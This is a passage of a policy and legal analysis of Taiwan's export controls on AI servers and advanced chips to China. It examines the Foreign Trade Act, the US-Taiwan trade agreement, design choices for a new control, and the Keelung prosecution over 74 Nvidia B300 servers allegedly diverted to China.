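| Obtaining a permit by fraud, or departing from its terms | 28 | A warning, a fine in the same range, or a trading ban; loss of registration in serious cases |
| Moving specially designated goods through a Taiwanese port to a restricted region without permission | 13, 27-2 | Officials may detain the goods and confiscate them or send them back |

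Some AI servers already need a permit, yet, as The Straits Times reported, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China are not a crime in Taiwan. The term "restricted region" almost certainly explains why.

China used to be a restricted area, along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria. A newspaper report, *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012), describes a ministry proposal to treat China as a non-restricted area except for a dozen kinds of machines for processing silicon wafers, such as lithography, etching and ion-implantation equipment. The change would remove criminal liability for other goods. Under this arrangement, a trader can go to prison for shipping an etching machine to China without a permit, but faces at most a fine for shipping an AI server.

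The 2012 report describes only a draft, but something like it probably took effect, because the situation in 2026 is hard to explain otherwise. If China were still a restricted region for all strategic goods, prosecutors could have used Article 27 against anyone who sent China a server that met one of the older entries.

Exporting AI servers to China without a permit will therefore become a crime only if the ministry both adds the servers to the control list and makes China a restricted region for them. If it took only the first step, exporters would need permits, but exporting without one would still be an administrative offence.

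Prosecutors in the Keelung case charged smugglers over false paperwork. A smuggler who invents a Japanese customer risks prison on that charge, but it doesn't apply to a trader who openly declares a buyer in Shanghai, because the trader has forged nothing.

The fines are small for this trade. NT$3 million is about $92,500, by Tom's Hardware's conversion, and a single B300 server costs several times that. The trading ban is a much greater threat to an established manufacturer, which would have little business left if it could neither import parts nor export servers. After an offence under Article 27, officials must impose a ban or cancel the company's registration. Article 31 lets a banned company complete transactions it had agreed earlier, once officials have verified them. A small trading firm set up for a few shipments has less to lose, and only the prison term is likely to worry the people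 behind it.

### The entity list

Taiwan's entity list has more than 11,480 organisations and individuals on it, according to a 9 June 2026 release from the International Trade Administration, the part of the ministry that handles permits (*國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*, 中央社訊息平台). The agency had just added 265 names from countries including Iran, Russia, Mexico, Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates, and removed 13. Customs will not release goods for anyone on the list without a permit.

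Officials take most of the names from the sanctions and control lists of the UN Security Council and friendly governments, and an interministerial meeting reviews the changes. The removals suggest the review is more than a formality, though 13 is small compared with 265.

Listing Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 was a larger political step. The US government had told Taiwan for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military. According to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), President Lai Ching-te's administration then reached the same conclusion itself. The listing made a permit compulsory, but it did not clearly make it a crime to sell without one. On a plain reading of the Act, the penalty still depends on the destination, so a company that sent AI servers to Huawei in Shenzhen without a permit would face the administrative penalties in Article 27-2.

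### What Taiwan promised the United States

Taiwan and the US signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February 2026 through the American Institute in Taiwan and Taipei's representative office in the United States, according to the US Trade Representative's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

In the preamble, the two sides say they intend to "increase bilateral alignment on economic and security matters". That wording is too general to require any particular control. Article 5.2 is more demanding and requires Taiwan to go beyond its existing arrangements. Thomson Reuters lists alignment on export controls among Taiwan's commitments. The agreement also takes the term "covered nations" from a US law on military procurement, where it means China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

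Aligning with US controls requires less than adopting them. When the plan became public in June, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that Taipei had agreed to follow the US approach "directionally" but had not decided how much of it to adopt, The Straits Times reported. Taiwan could probably satisfy the agreement with a control that has the same purpose as the American one but different procedures.

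The agreement did not take effect when it was signed. World Trade Scanner's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* listed a review by Taiwan's legislature as a step still to come. Under Article 7 of the Foreign Trade Act, a trade agreement that requires a new law or a change to an existing one takes effect only after the legislature has completed its procedures.

The ministry can impose the planned control without waiting for this, because Article 13 already lets it control strategic goods to protect national security and to carry out "international cooperation and agreements". Even if the legislature rejected the whole agreement, the ministry could list AI servers on national security grounds.

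The agreement does give Taipei a strong reason to act. The US agreed to hold its tariff on most Taiwanese goods at 15%. It also agreed to treat Taiwan favourably in its national-security investigation of semiconductor imports, taking into account how closely the two align on security. Moving slowly on export controls would put that treatment at risk for semiconductors, Taiwan's largest industry.

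Taiwan's government has publicly given a more traditional reason. TIPLO's *U.S., Taiwan sign reciprocal trade pact, bolstering bilateral strategic economic ties* reports that the government gave an assurance that it would keep refining its controls to prevent diversion for weapons of mass destruction. That purpose fits the existing list well but fits AI servers less easily, since most Chinese buyers want the servers for commercial software. Officials who rely on this reason will have to explain why the control covers every customer in China.

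### From the June report to the December statement

Bloomberg broke the news on 9 June 2026 that officials were considering limits on AI chip sales to all customers in China, probably for chips above a certain processing power. Shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2% and 4.4% the next morning, according to The Straits Times. The ministry confirmed only that it was consulting the US on "the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control".

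On 17 June the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators pressing for tighter controls after the Super Micro allegations that his ministry had begun revising the relevant laws. TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that he wanted to finish quickly but first had to reach agreement with the national security authorities, the science and technology council and the finance ministry. The finance ministry's consent matters in practice because it oversees customs. In July the legislature's legal bureau advised officials to carry out checks earlier, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前*.

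自由時報 reported Kung as saying that some Taiwanese measures would in future "correspond to" American ones. A few days later, in October, he confirmed that AI servers and advanced chips would be listed. Tom's Hardware gave the penalties as up to five years in prison and a fine of around $92,500, which are the maximums already in Article 27. The government therefore seems to intend to bring AI servers under an existing crime rather than create a new one.

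The ministry's statement of 6 December responded to foreign media reports that Nvidia, to comply with the latest US rules, had asked Taiwanese server makers including Compal and Asustek to pause shipments. According to the headline of 徐 (2026), *輝達傳急令台廠暫停出貨！仁寶、華碩入列 連已批准訂單也得重審*, even approved orders would need another review. The ministry based its review of chip controls on the commitments in the trade agreement and its authority under the Foreign Trade Act, according to 三立新聞網's *經濟部：研議擴大高階晶片等出口管制配套作法*. The ministry also said that several cases of suspected diversion through third countries had reached judicial investigation.

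Beijing objected to the plan from the start, but exporters had no draft to read in December because the ministry had not finished its work. Several decisions will determine how the control works.

### Listing goods or listing buyers

A list of buyers is easy to run because it doesn't affect any other trade. It works against large, well-known companies such as Huawei, which cannot easily change their names. It does little against diversion, because a smuggler can order through any company that isn't listed, however many names Taiwan adds. The buyer on the order form is often a shell company or an apparently respectable firm in a third country.

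If the ministry lists the goods, a server needs a permit whoever orders it, so a buyer gains nothing by using a name that raises no suspicion. Customs officers also have an easier job, because they can check a machine against a technical description but can seldom tell who is behind a company in Osaka. Most of the burden falls on lawful trade. Taiwan exports so many servers that even a short delay for each shipment would add up.

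Existing rules can reduce the delay for large manufacturers. A company with an approved internal compliance programme, meaning its own system for checking customers, can get one three-year permit covering several countries, buyers and end users. In return, it sends the trade administration a review of its internal controls every March. These permits would let most of the trade continue without long delays, but they rely on the company to check its own customers, and it may not do so carefully if it wants the sale. The ministry could limit this risk by excluding distributors and resellers from multi-buyer permits for AI servers, since their customers change most often.

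The government has chosen to list goods, which is the right choice if the aim is to catch diversion. The entity list will remain useful for products not on the control list.

### Acting by notice or changing the statute

The ministry can change the control list by publishing a notice, which it can easily revise when Nvidia releases a new chip. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the ministry set a 60-day preview period for the 18 additions it proposed in November 2025. If it did the same for AI servers and published a draft on 7 December 2026, the control could begin in early February 2027 at the earliest.

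The government can withdraw a notice as easily as it can issue one. In 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over the location of its representative office there, and reversed the decision two days later, according to The Straits Times. An exporter who expects the government to back down has less reason to invest in compliance. A statute would be harder to reverse, but it would have to pass a legislature in which opposition parties have held the majority since 2024.

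Some changes need a statute. The ministry cannot use a notice to raise the five-year maximum or to make permit fraud a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, which now punishes it with a fine or a trading ban. It would probably also need new legislation to copy the US foreign direct product rule in full. Taken literally, the alignment Chuang reported would mean claiming authority over a server made in Mexico with Taiwanese technology, but the Foreign Trade Act deals with exports, imports and related activities. Taiwan could align more modestly by adding the goods covered by the US rule to its own list, which requires only a notice.

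Article 5 of the Act provides another route, but it would work badly. It allows the government to prohibit or control trade with a particular country on national security grounds. The cabinet must approve the measure, which must then go to the legislature for ratification within a month of publication. A trader who broke the rule would face only a fine of up to NT$3 million or a trading ban under Article 28, with no prison term.

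In June Kung spoke of revising laws, but in December the ministry cited its existing authority. That and the familiar penalties make a ministry notice the more likely first step. The drafters would have to define the goods precisely, because whether a trader can go to prison would depend on a few lines in that notice.

### Covering China alone or third countries too

Kung and the June report both described the new crime in terms of shipments to China. A control limited to China would need the fewest permits and would not affect sales to Germany or the United States. Taiwan already has similar controls for Russia and Belarus, with a separate catalogue of high-tech goods and a fine of NT$1 million for a first offence, according to Global Sanctions, a sanctions information site.

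However, smugglers seldom declare China as the destination. If exporters needed no permit to ship to Japan or Malaysia, they would not have to declare an end user to the trade administration, and officials would have much less to investigate afterwards. In its December statement, the ministry named diversion through third places as its main concern, and a permit requirement for China alone would miss most such shipments at the border.

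Article 13 requires a permit to export AI servers anywhere once they are on the ordinary control list, so the main decision is about exceptions and penalties. Under the existing regulations, the ministry may waive the permit for exports to the United States or Japan if the exporter has an approved compliance programme and has checked the buyer against the entity list. (The official English wording is clumsy, but this is the only reading that makes sense.) The servers in the Keelung case allegedly travelled through Japan. If the ministry adds AI servers to the list without changing this waiver, an approved exporter could send them to a new customer in Osaka without a permit.

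The penalty for exporting without a permit may depend on whether prosecutors can prove where the exporter meant the goods to go. Suppose a distributor ships servers to Malaysia without a permit, and the buyer there sends them on to Shenzhen. If prosecutors can prove that the distributor intended the servers for China, they can argue that Article 27 applies, with its prison term. Otherwise, the offence is an unpermitted export to Malaysia, which brings administrative penalties. The ministry could remove the need for that proof by making Malaysia a restricted region too, but honest exporters would then face prison over a missing permit for a friendly country, which few officials are likely to want. It would be better to require permits for all destinations, with full declarations of the end user, so that prosecutors can compare the declared end user with whoever received the servers.

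A notice limited to China should also name Hong Kong and Macau. Taiwan has a separate statute for dealings with those territories, so a defence lawyer could argue that "mainland China" does not include them. Taipei Times reported that Taiwanese authorities suspected at least one batch of servers in the Keelung case went from Japan to Hong Kong.

The drafters also need to address goods in transit. Under Article 13, goods passing through a Taiwanese port to a restricted region need permission only if the ministry has designated them as "specific" strategic goods. Without that designation, a server built in Thailand could be flown to Shanghai through Taoyuan without being covered by the new control. This is a practical concern because the US indictment over Super Micro servers describes goods that passed through Taiwan.

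### Copying US thresholds and names or judging each case

Taiwan has strong reasons to copy the American performance threshold. Exporters already have to work out whether a chip's TPP reaches 4,800, and a second formula would double that work without making anyone safer. If Taiwan set a higher limit, such as 10,000, a smuggler could also ship chips with a TPP of 8,000 to China and face prosecution only in the United States. TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) also described the plan as a limit on computing power.

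More than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China are chips and components for information and communications products, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). Nearly all of these are ordinary parts for phones, cars and household goods. A precise threshold lets customs leave this trade alone, whereas a vague ban on "advanced chips" would make much of Taiwan's trade with China uncertain.

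If Taiwan's rules automatically adopted every US change, Taiwanese exporters would have had to prepare for the worldwide licensing system that BIS published in 2025 and then declined to enforce. A US agency would also be deciding what counts as a crime in Taiwan, without any Taiwanese official reviewing the change. The ministry could instead copy the current US threshold and review it whenever Washington changes its own, though Taiwan's rules would then lag by a few weeks.

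A threshold also leaves open which applications to approve. The US now allows some H200 sales to China, but only from the United States. Taiwan could approve direct shipments that the US would refuse, refuse sales that the US has licensed, or follow each US decision. Approving shipments that the US would refuse would be pointless while US rules apply to the goods. Refusing sales that the US has licensed would be legally possible but hard to explain to Taiwanese manufacturers.

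Taiwan can adopt US technical thresholds more easily than US lists of restricted companies. Anyone with a data sheet can check a chip's TPP, but the evidence for a US listing may be secret or out of date, and the listing may reflect American policy aims that Taiwan does not share. In August 2026 a Taiwan-based think-tank researcher advised the government against adopting every US designation automatically. The researcher instead recommended reviewing the companies that Washington listed before 2022 and closing the gaps in Taiwan's own list, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026).

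This advice is sensible. Reviewing older listings is a limited task that officials can finish, and it would deal with companies that Washington has treated as a risk for years. But when the US lists a new front company, Taiwanese officials may need months to reach their own view, and in the meantime the company can keep buying products outside the control list. A temporary listing that lapses unless officials confirm it would reduce this delay while keeping the decision in Taiwan. The choice will matter less for AI servers than for other products, because once the servers are on the control list they need a permit whatever the buyer's record.

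### The cost to exporters

Industry's main objection is the expense. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News quoted industry insiders as saying that the ban was "bound to increase corporate compliance costs". Global Times repeated the remark in an article attacking the plan, but the objection is reasonable because companies would have to classify their products, investigate their customers, apply for permits and keep records.

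Gigabyte has suspended some of its server orders for Southeast Asia until it has the necessary export licences, according to 商傳媒, and the region accounts for 20% to 25% of its server business. The larger manufacturers Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are assessing how licensing will affect their supply chains and delivery times. Gigabyte said that overall demand had not fallen, so its immediate problem is delay rather than lost customers.

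These delays, however, appear to come from the new US rule, so exporters will face them whatever Taiwan does. A Taiwanese control would add only the burden of any requirements beyond the US ones. That burden could be modest for a company that already investigates its customers to satisfy BIS, provided that Taiwan accepts the same documents and uses the same definitions. It would be heavier for small distributors that have paid little attention to US law, and putting that burden on them is largely the purpose of the control.

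The government replies that compliance protects the companies themselves. In its December statement, the ministry urged them to investigate their customers so that violations do not damage their reputations and interests, 三立新聞網 reported. This is persuasive for a large manufacturer, because losing access to Nvidia's chips would cost far more than a compliance department. But it doesn't address the complaint about delay. Delay depends on how many people the trade administration assigns to the applications, how long they are allowed to take over each one, and what happens to orders placed before the control began.

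## The Keelung case: 130 servers ordered, 74 delivered to China

Nvidia and Super Micro already check their customers to comply with US rules. A prosecution in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, gives an unusually detailed account of how those checks can fail. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors there indicted nine people over an order for 130 B300 servers. The buyer had told Super Micro the machines would stay in Taiwan, but prosecutors allege 74 of them went to customers in China. The account of who did what comes from the prosecutors, and no court has tested it.

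The case grew out of a drug investigation by Taiwan's coast guard, according to SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. After the first arrests in May, investigators searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters and two other companies on 29 June (王, 2026, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*). In July a court ordered a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office detained, bringing the number of people in custody to seven, SETN reported.

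Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists the defendants by surname:

| Company | Part in the sale | Person charged |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Taiwan office | Approved the order | Chang, distribution manager |
| Super Micro, Taiwan branch | Sold the servers | Lin and Wang, sales managers |
| Albatron Technology | Distributor | Lu, chief executive |
| Flying Tiger Technology | Buyer and declared end user | Chen, president |
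| Chief Telecom | Data centre named as the place of use | Tsai, project manager |
| Chance See International | Customs clearance | Yu, head of the company |
| Long Wins | Trading company that allegedly helped find a Chinese buyer | Another man named Wang, head of the company |
| Quintai Electronics | Allegedly issued false invoices | Ho, head of the company |

Some reports count eight defendants because they leave out Ho, whom prosecutors charged only over the invoices. Neither total includes the man who actually runs Flying Tiger, who is also named Chen. He is still at large, and prosecutors have not indicted him.

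Super Micro was to deliver the servers in three stages, of two, 64 and 64. Everything from the first two stages allegedly reached China, along with eight servers from the third. At eight chips per server, the totals are:

| Route | Servers | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | 400 |
| Directly to China | 16 | 128 |
| Through Japan, then Hong Kong | 8 | 64 |
| **Total delivered to China** | **74** | **592** |
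| Stopped in Taiwan on the way to Japan | 56 | 448 |
| **Total ordered** | **130** | **1,040** |

The 592 chips have about the same TPP as 2,000 H200s. That is more than two and a half times the amount of rented computing power that BIS now treats as significant. The shipment is small compared with the largest data centres, but it would be a useful cluster for a company that cannot legally buy B300s.

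### What the sellers asked of the buyer

Super Micro's Taiwan branch sells B300 servers only to companies on Nvidia's approved-customer list. The list is meant to keep out front companies before anyone negotiates an order. Focus Taiwan reported that Flying Tiger was on the list and that prosecutors have not disclosed how it got there. In February 2025, Flying Tiger took control of a company in Japan to use as a staging point, according to 王 (2026) in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*.

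Flying Tiger's line of business was an obvious warning sign. The company traded servers, so an order for 1,040 restricted chips for its own use meant it was either entering a new and very expensive business or planning to sell them. A seller can infer little about an order that size from the customer's place on an approved list unless someone reviews the customer again.

The end-user statement should have identified the servers' actual operator and location. Flying Tiger declared that it was the end user and would install the servers in space rented from Chief Telecom. Chief Telecom's data centre exists, but the lease was allegedly a sham, SETN reported.

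Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger could not afford the servers, that a Chinese company paid for them, and that Chang hid both facts. Albatron, a publicly listed distributor that Super Micro already knew, placed the order on Flying Tiger's behalf. As a result, Super Micro never looked into where the money came from, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwan chip smuggling indictments raise questions about corporate compliance and legal loopholes*. Checking a bank statement from the declared end user would have been a better test than relying on its signature.

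Buyers also had to promise not to resell. That promise lets the seller cut off a customer who breaks it, but it can't prevent resale unless someone later checks on the servers. Delivery in stages gave the sellers a good chance to check. After Flying Tiger received the first two servers, its original customer could not pay, and Lu allegedly introduced a Chinese one. If an inspector had visited Chief Telecom then and asked to see the two servers running, the next 64 might never have left the warehouse. Instead, prosecutors allege, the two Chens gave Super Micro's branch another false statement, and the branch delivered the servers. By the third stage, an inspector should have been able to find 66 servers in the data centre.

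### The site inspection and the release of the goods

Large orders require an inspection by sales staff and technicians from both Nvidia and Super Micro. Focus Taiwan and PBS put the threshold at more than eight servers, while 王 and Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* put it at eight or more. An order for 130 is far above either. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the rule, because a threshold of more than eight would let a buyer order exactly eight servers, with 64 chips, without an inspection.

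The inspection is meant to identify buyers who have nowhere to run the servers. According to prosecutors, this buyer had nowhere to run 130 of them because Chief Telecom's facility lacked the electricity and bandwidth. An eight-chip B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so 130 need roughly 1.8 megawatts before cooling. An engineer could have compared that figure with the rented power supply in a few minutes.

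Notebookcheck reported that employees of both companies took part in an inspection of the site. The defendants allegedly knew about the shortfall and concealed it, and Chang told senior people at Nvidia by email that the verification was complete. Prosecutors have also charged the data centre's project manager, so the data centre was not an independent source.

Nvidia's approval was the last internal check before Super Micro released the goods. It could catch earlier mistakes only if Nvidia's managers saw the evidence, but they seem to have relied on the email. Prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" in releasing the chips.

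The scheme could also have been stopped during the second delivery. Wang of Super Micro allegedly told his colleague Lin that he had found out where the servers were going, and Lin agreed to give him a share of the proceeds. Training staff to spot diversion would not have helped in this case, because Wang had already spotted it.

Tom's Hardware quotes the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes as concluding that the compliance system "was defeated from the inside". That is a fair description of the inspection, since honest inspectors would probably have failed the site, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole case. Somebody outside the sales team could have used documents to check the buyer's line of business, the source of its money and the capacity of its data centre.

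### What customs saw

Taiwanese customs officers had no part in the sale to Flying Tiger because the buyer and the declared place of use were both in Taiwan. They could act only when someone presented the servers for export. Taipei Times (2026) reports that officers detected irregularities in the last 56 servers, bound for a company in Japan, and stopped them. If the servers fell under one of the older entries on Taiwan's control list, a missing permit would have given officers firm grounds to stop them.

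The other 74 servers reached China, 16 of them directly. PBS reported that prosecutors have charged the head of the customs clearance company and allege that some defendants set up fake websites and falsified information to get around the restrictions.

Each of the 74 exports contradicted the end-user statement. Super Micro's file listed the servers as staying permanently in Taiwan, while the export paperwork recorded them as leaving for another country. Anyone with both documents would have seen the mismatch, but Super Micro had no reason to receive the export declaration, and customs had no reason to ask for Super Micro's file. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) points out that the alleged scheme relied only on paperwork that gave the wrong destination, without hacking or counterfeit hardware.

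### Why the charges were breach of trust and forgery

Prosecutors charged the eight people involved in the server sales with breach of trust and forging documents. The exports themselves were not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors could not base the case on them.

Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, a person who manages someone else's affairs commits breach of trust by violating that duty for unlawful gain and thereby harming the other's property or interests. The charge fits an employee who deceives an employer, and prosecutors can charge participating outsiders as accomplices. The forgery charge covers the false documents, including the end-user papers.

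Under these charges, the legal victims are largely Nvidia and Super Micro. In their statement, prosecutors stress that the defendants were "fully aware" of the two companies' controls, and accuse them of "increasing corporate compliance costs" as well as damaging Taiwan's image abroad. If Super Micro received full payment for the 74 servers, defence lawyers can ask what property the company lost. Prosecutors will probably point to the cost of investigations and the risk of US penalties, but they would not need to show any such loss if the export were itself the offence.

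Lu, Lin and Ho are also charged with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act. Ho allegedly issued four false invoices to Lu to hide the flow of about NT$39 million out of Albatron. This is the heaviest charge in the case, carrying three to ten years in prison, and it concerns the theft of a listed company's money, regardless of what the company sells.

Prosecutors asked the court to sentence Chang and three others to five years, which they describe as the legal maximum. They asked for leniency for Ho and Lu, who they say confessed fully and cooperated, 王 reported.

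### What the companies said, and the case since August

Nvidia's spokesman, Patrick Rutherford, said the company would work with the Taiwanese authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible". PBS reported that Super Micro said its own cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees. According to Notebookcheck, the company says it is not a target of the investigation. Super Micro had dismissed several employees a few days before the indictment, after an internal inquiry into smuggling allegations in the United States. The separate US indictment, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, names a different man called Chang, who worked for Super Micro.

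Neither reply explains why an email was enough to release more than a thousand restricted chips. Super Micro's later cooperation is useful to prosecutors and may deserve credit, but it doesn't show whether the checks were adequate.

In mid-November foreign media reported that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese political figures for help over the case. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about it, according to SETN. No verdict had come out by early December 2026.

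### The same shipments under the planned control

Suppose the ministry adds AI servers to the control list for all destinations and makes China, including Hong Kong, a restricted region for them. The new crime could not apply to exports that took place before it existed. If the same events happened again afterwards, the law would treat them as follows:

| Event | Position under the planned control | Who could be liable |
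|---|---|---|
| Flying Tiger gives Super Micro a false end-user statement | No export offence, because the sale is inside Taiwan; forgery, as now | Anyone who made or knowingly used the statement |
| Super Micro delivers the servers in Taiwan | No Taiwanese permit needed | Nobody, under export law |
| 16 servers leave for China without a permit | A crime when they are exported | The exporter and anyone who knowingly helped |
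| 58 servers leave for Indonesia or Japan without a permit | The same crime if the exporter meant them for China; otherwise an administrative offence | The same people, if prosecutors can prove what they knew |
| 56 servers reach customs without a permit | Customs can refuse to release them | The exporter, though perhaps not for a completed crime |

The control would therefore not have affected the order. Flying Tiger could still have bought 130 servers from a Taiwanese distributor without officials knowing, and the sellers' own checks would have been the only safeguard until the goods reached a port or airport.

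Under a permit rule, the exporter would have had to name an end user in Indonesia or Japan, although Flying Tiger had told Super Micro that the servers would stay in Taiwan. A trade official who telephoned Super Micro to confirm the sale would have uncovered the lie. If the exporter had no permit, customs would have had a reason to hold all the servers it recognised, even if nothing else looked irregular. The rule would be less useful if the papers described the servers as some other product, because officers would have to open the crates to identify them.

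Prosecutors would also have an easier case over the 16 servers that went directly to China. They would need to prove that the goods were on the list and left for China, and that the defendants knew this. Whether Nvidia suffered a loss would no longer matter. For the 50 servers sent through Indonesia, they would have to prove the intended destination, but the alleged facts support this strongly, because the Chinese buyers were arranged in advance and a Chinese company supplied the money.

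The employees' liability would also depend on what they knew. If Chang knew the servers were going to China when he vouched for the inspection, prosecutors could charge him with helping an illegal export. A manager who was merely careless would commit no crime under either set of rules.

Two gaps would remain. Permit fraud would still not be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, so if the exporter lied to get a permit for Indonesia, prosecutors would have to argue that the permit did not authorise a delivery to China, or charge forgery instead. Prosecutors might also have a weaker export charge for the 56 servers that never left than if those servers had been shipped, because Taiwanese criminal law punishes an attempt only where a statute expressly provides for it, and Article 27 is aimed at the shipment itself.

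Sentences would hardly change, because prosecutors are already seeking five years for four of the defendants.

### The maximum fine and the gain per server

Prosecutors put the illicit money from the 74 servers at $21,205,531, or about NT$675 million. 王 describes this sum with a Chinese term that means illegal gain, Domino Theory calls it profit, and Focus Taiwan calls it "proceeds", which could mean everything the buyers paid.

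The sum is almost certainly profit rather than revenue, though it may not account for every payment to the other participants. Divided among 74 servers, it comes to about $287,000 each. A lawful buyer pays roughly $500,000 for a B300 server, and The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the Chinese grey-market price had reached $1 million. If $287,000 were the selling price, Flying Tiger would have sold scarce machines for little more than half of what they cost. A profit of $287,000 per server implies a selling price of nearly $800,000, which is plausible given the grey-market price.

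The maximum fine under the Foreign Trade Act is NT$3 million. The alleged gain is about NT$9.1 million on one server, three times the maximum fine, and 225 times the fine on all 74. The servers went to China in four batches. Even if a court treated each batch as a separate offence and imposed the maximum fine for each, the fines would total NT$12 million, less than 2% of the alleged gain.

Fines can exceed NT$3 million, however. Article 58 of the Criminal Code lets a judge raise a criminal fine up to the amount the offender gained, and the Administrative Penalty Act has a similar rule for administrative fines. Courts can also confiscate the proceeds of a crime, so a trader caught with the money could in principle lose all of it. In the Keelung case, the money would be hard to collect because prosecutors say the $21.2 million went to the Chen who is still at large.

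Stopping the goods may cost the people behind such a scheme more than any fine. At half a million dollars each, the 56 servers still in Taiwan are worth about $28 million, more than the entire alleged profit on the 74 that got through. If a court confiscates them, whoever paid for them, possibly a buyer in China, will bear the loss.

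## Where to place the checks: at manufacture in Taiwan or through US law abroad

Taiwanese customs officers could hold the last 56 servers in the Keelung case because they were still in Taiwan. US law had a broader ban and a longer maximum sentence, but US officials had no power to open the crates there.

Under control at the point of manufacture, the government of the place where companies make and ship the goods enforces the rules. Under extraterritorial control, a state applies its rules to conduct outside its own territory, as the US does when it requires a licence for a sale from Taipei to Shanghai. US rules apply whatever Taiwan decides, so Taiwan has to decide what its own checks should add to them and at which stage of production or sale to put those checks.

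### The two kinds of enforcement compared

The middle column assumes that the ministry lists AI servers and makes China a restricted region for them.

| | Control in Taiwan | US law applied abroad |
|---|---|---|
| People | Anyone who acts in Taiwan | Anyone who deals in goods subject to US rules, though US officials can arrest only people in the US or in a country that will hand them over |
| Goods | Listed goods leaving Taiwan | The same goods anywhere, including after resale |
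| Search and seizure | Prosecutors, coast guard and customs | Only with the help of Taiwanese officials |
| Evidence | Phones, offices, leases, local bank records, the servers themselves | Records of US companies and banks, plus whatever Taiwan shares |
| Time of the check | Before the goods leave | Before the sale if the seller applies for a licence, otherwise usually after delivery |
| Penalties officials can carry out | Prison, confiscation, trading bans | Loss of US supplies, fines on firms with US assets, prison for anyone in custody |
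| Who pays | Taiwanese exporters, customs and the trade administration | Exporters and data-centre operators in many countries |
| Acceptance | Little legal dispute, except from Beijing | Long-standing objections from other states |

The US can gather evidence on these sales even though it has no police powers in Taiwan. Nvidia and Super Micro are American companies, so US prosecutors can obtain their emails and sales files. Dollar payments between two Asian banks usually pass through a bank in New York, which keeps a record. But someone has to suspect a sale before investigators will look for these records. Taiwan's coast guard came across the Keelung case during a drug investigation, and only a local force makes discoveries of that kind.

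The penalties in Taiwan could become much heavier. The legislature's economics committee held a hearing on the Foreign Trade Act on 2 November 2026. In *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS (公視新聞) confirmed that China is on the list of restricted regions only for 12 kinds of wafer-making equipment, so there is no matching criminal penalty for chips. Legislators from the ruling party want a new Article 13-2 with up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. The article would also cover goods that reach China by transshipment or resale through other places, according to *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制*, a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays Taiwanese newspapers. The trade administration replied that the current Act already lets it announce controlled goods and regions, and that it would respect the legislature's decision.

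A maximum prison sentence of ten years would bring Taiwan closer to the US maximum of 20. The maximum proposed fine is still small, about what prosecutors say the Keelung defendants gained on a single server.

The US approach puts much of the burden on countries that had no part in making the rules. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026), from the South Korean site iNews24, reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg the November rule would dampen demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centres. A Taiwanese permit system would burden Taiwan's own exporters and officials more, but they could complain to a government that is accountable to them.

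### The legal argument over extraterritorial control

International lawyers distinguish between making a rule about conduct abroad and enforcing it there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The court left states much freer to apply their laws within their own territory to events abroad. US export controls depend on that freedom. BIS can write rules for a trader in Taipei and punish the trader's company from Washington, but American agents may not raid the company's office without Taiwan's permission.

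Defenders of the US rules argue that a foundry consents to them by buying American machines, since it knows the conditions attached and can buy elsewhere. They also rely on the protective principle, which allows a state to punish acts abroad that threaten its security, such as forging its currency. They add that nearly all advanced AI chips come from factories outside the United States, so a control that stopped at the US border would miss most of the trade.

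Critics reply that goods have no nationality. The European Community made this argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its Soviet order despite the US ban. The court found that neither the protective principle nor the effects of the sale on the United States justified the ban. The administration lifted the restrictions that November.

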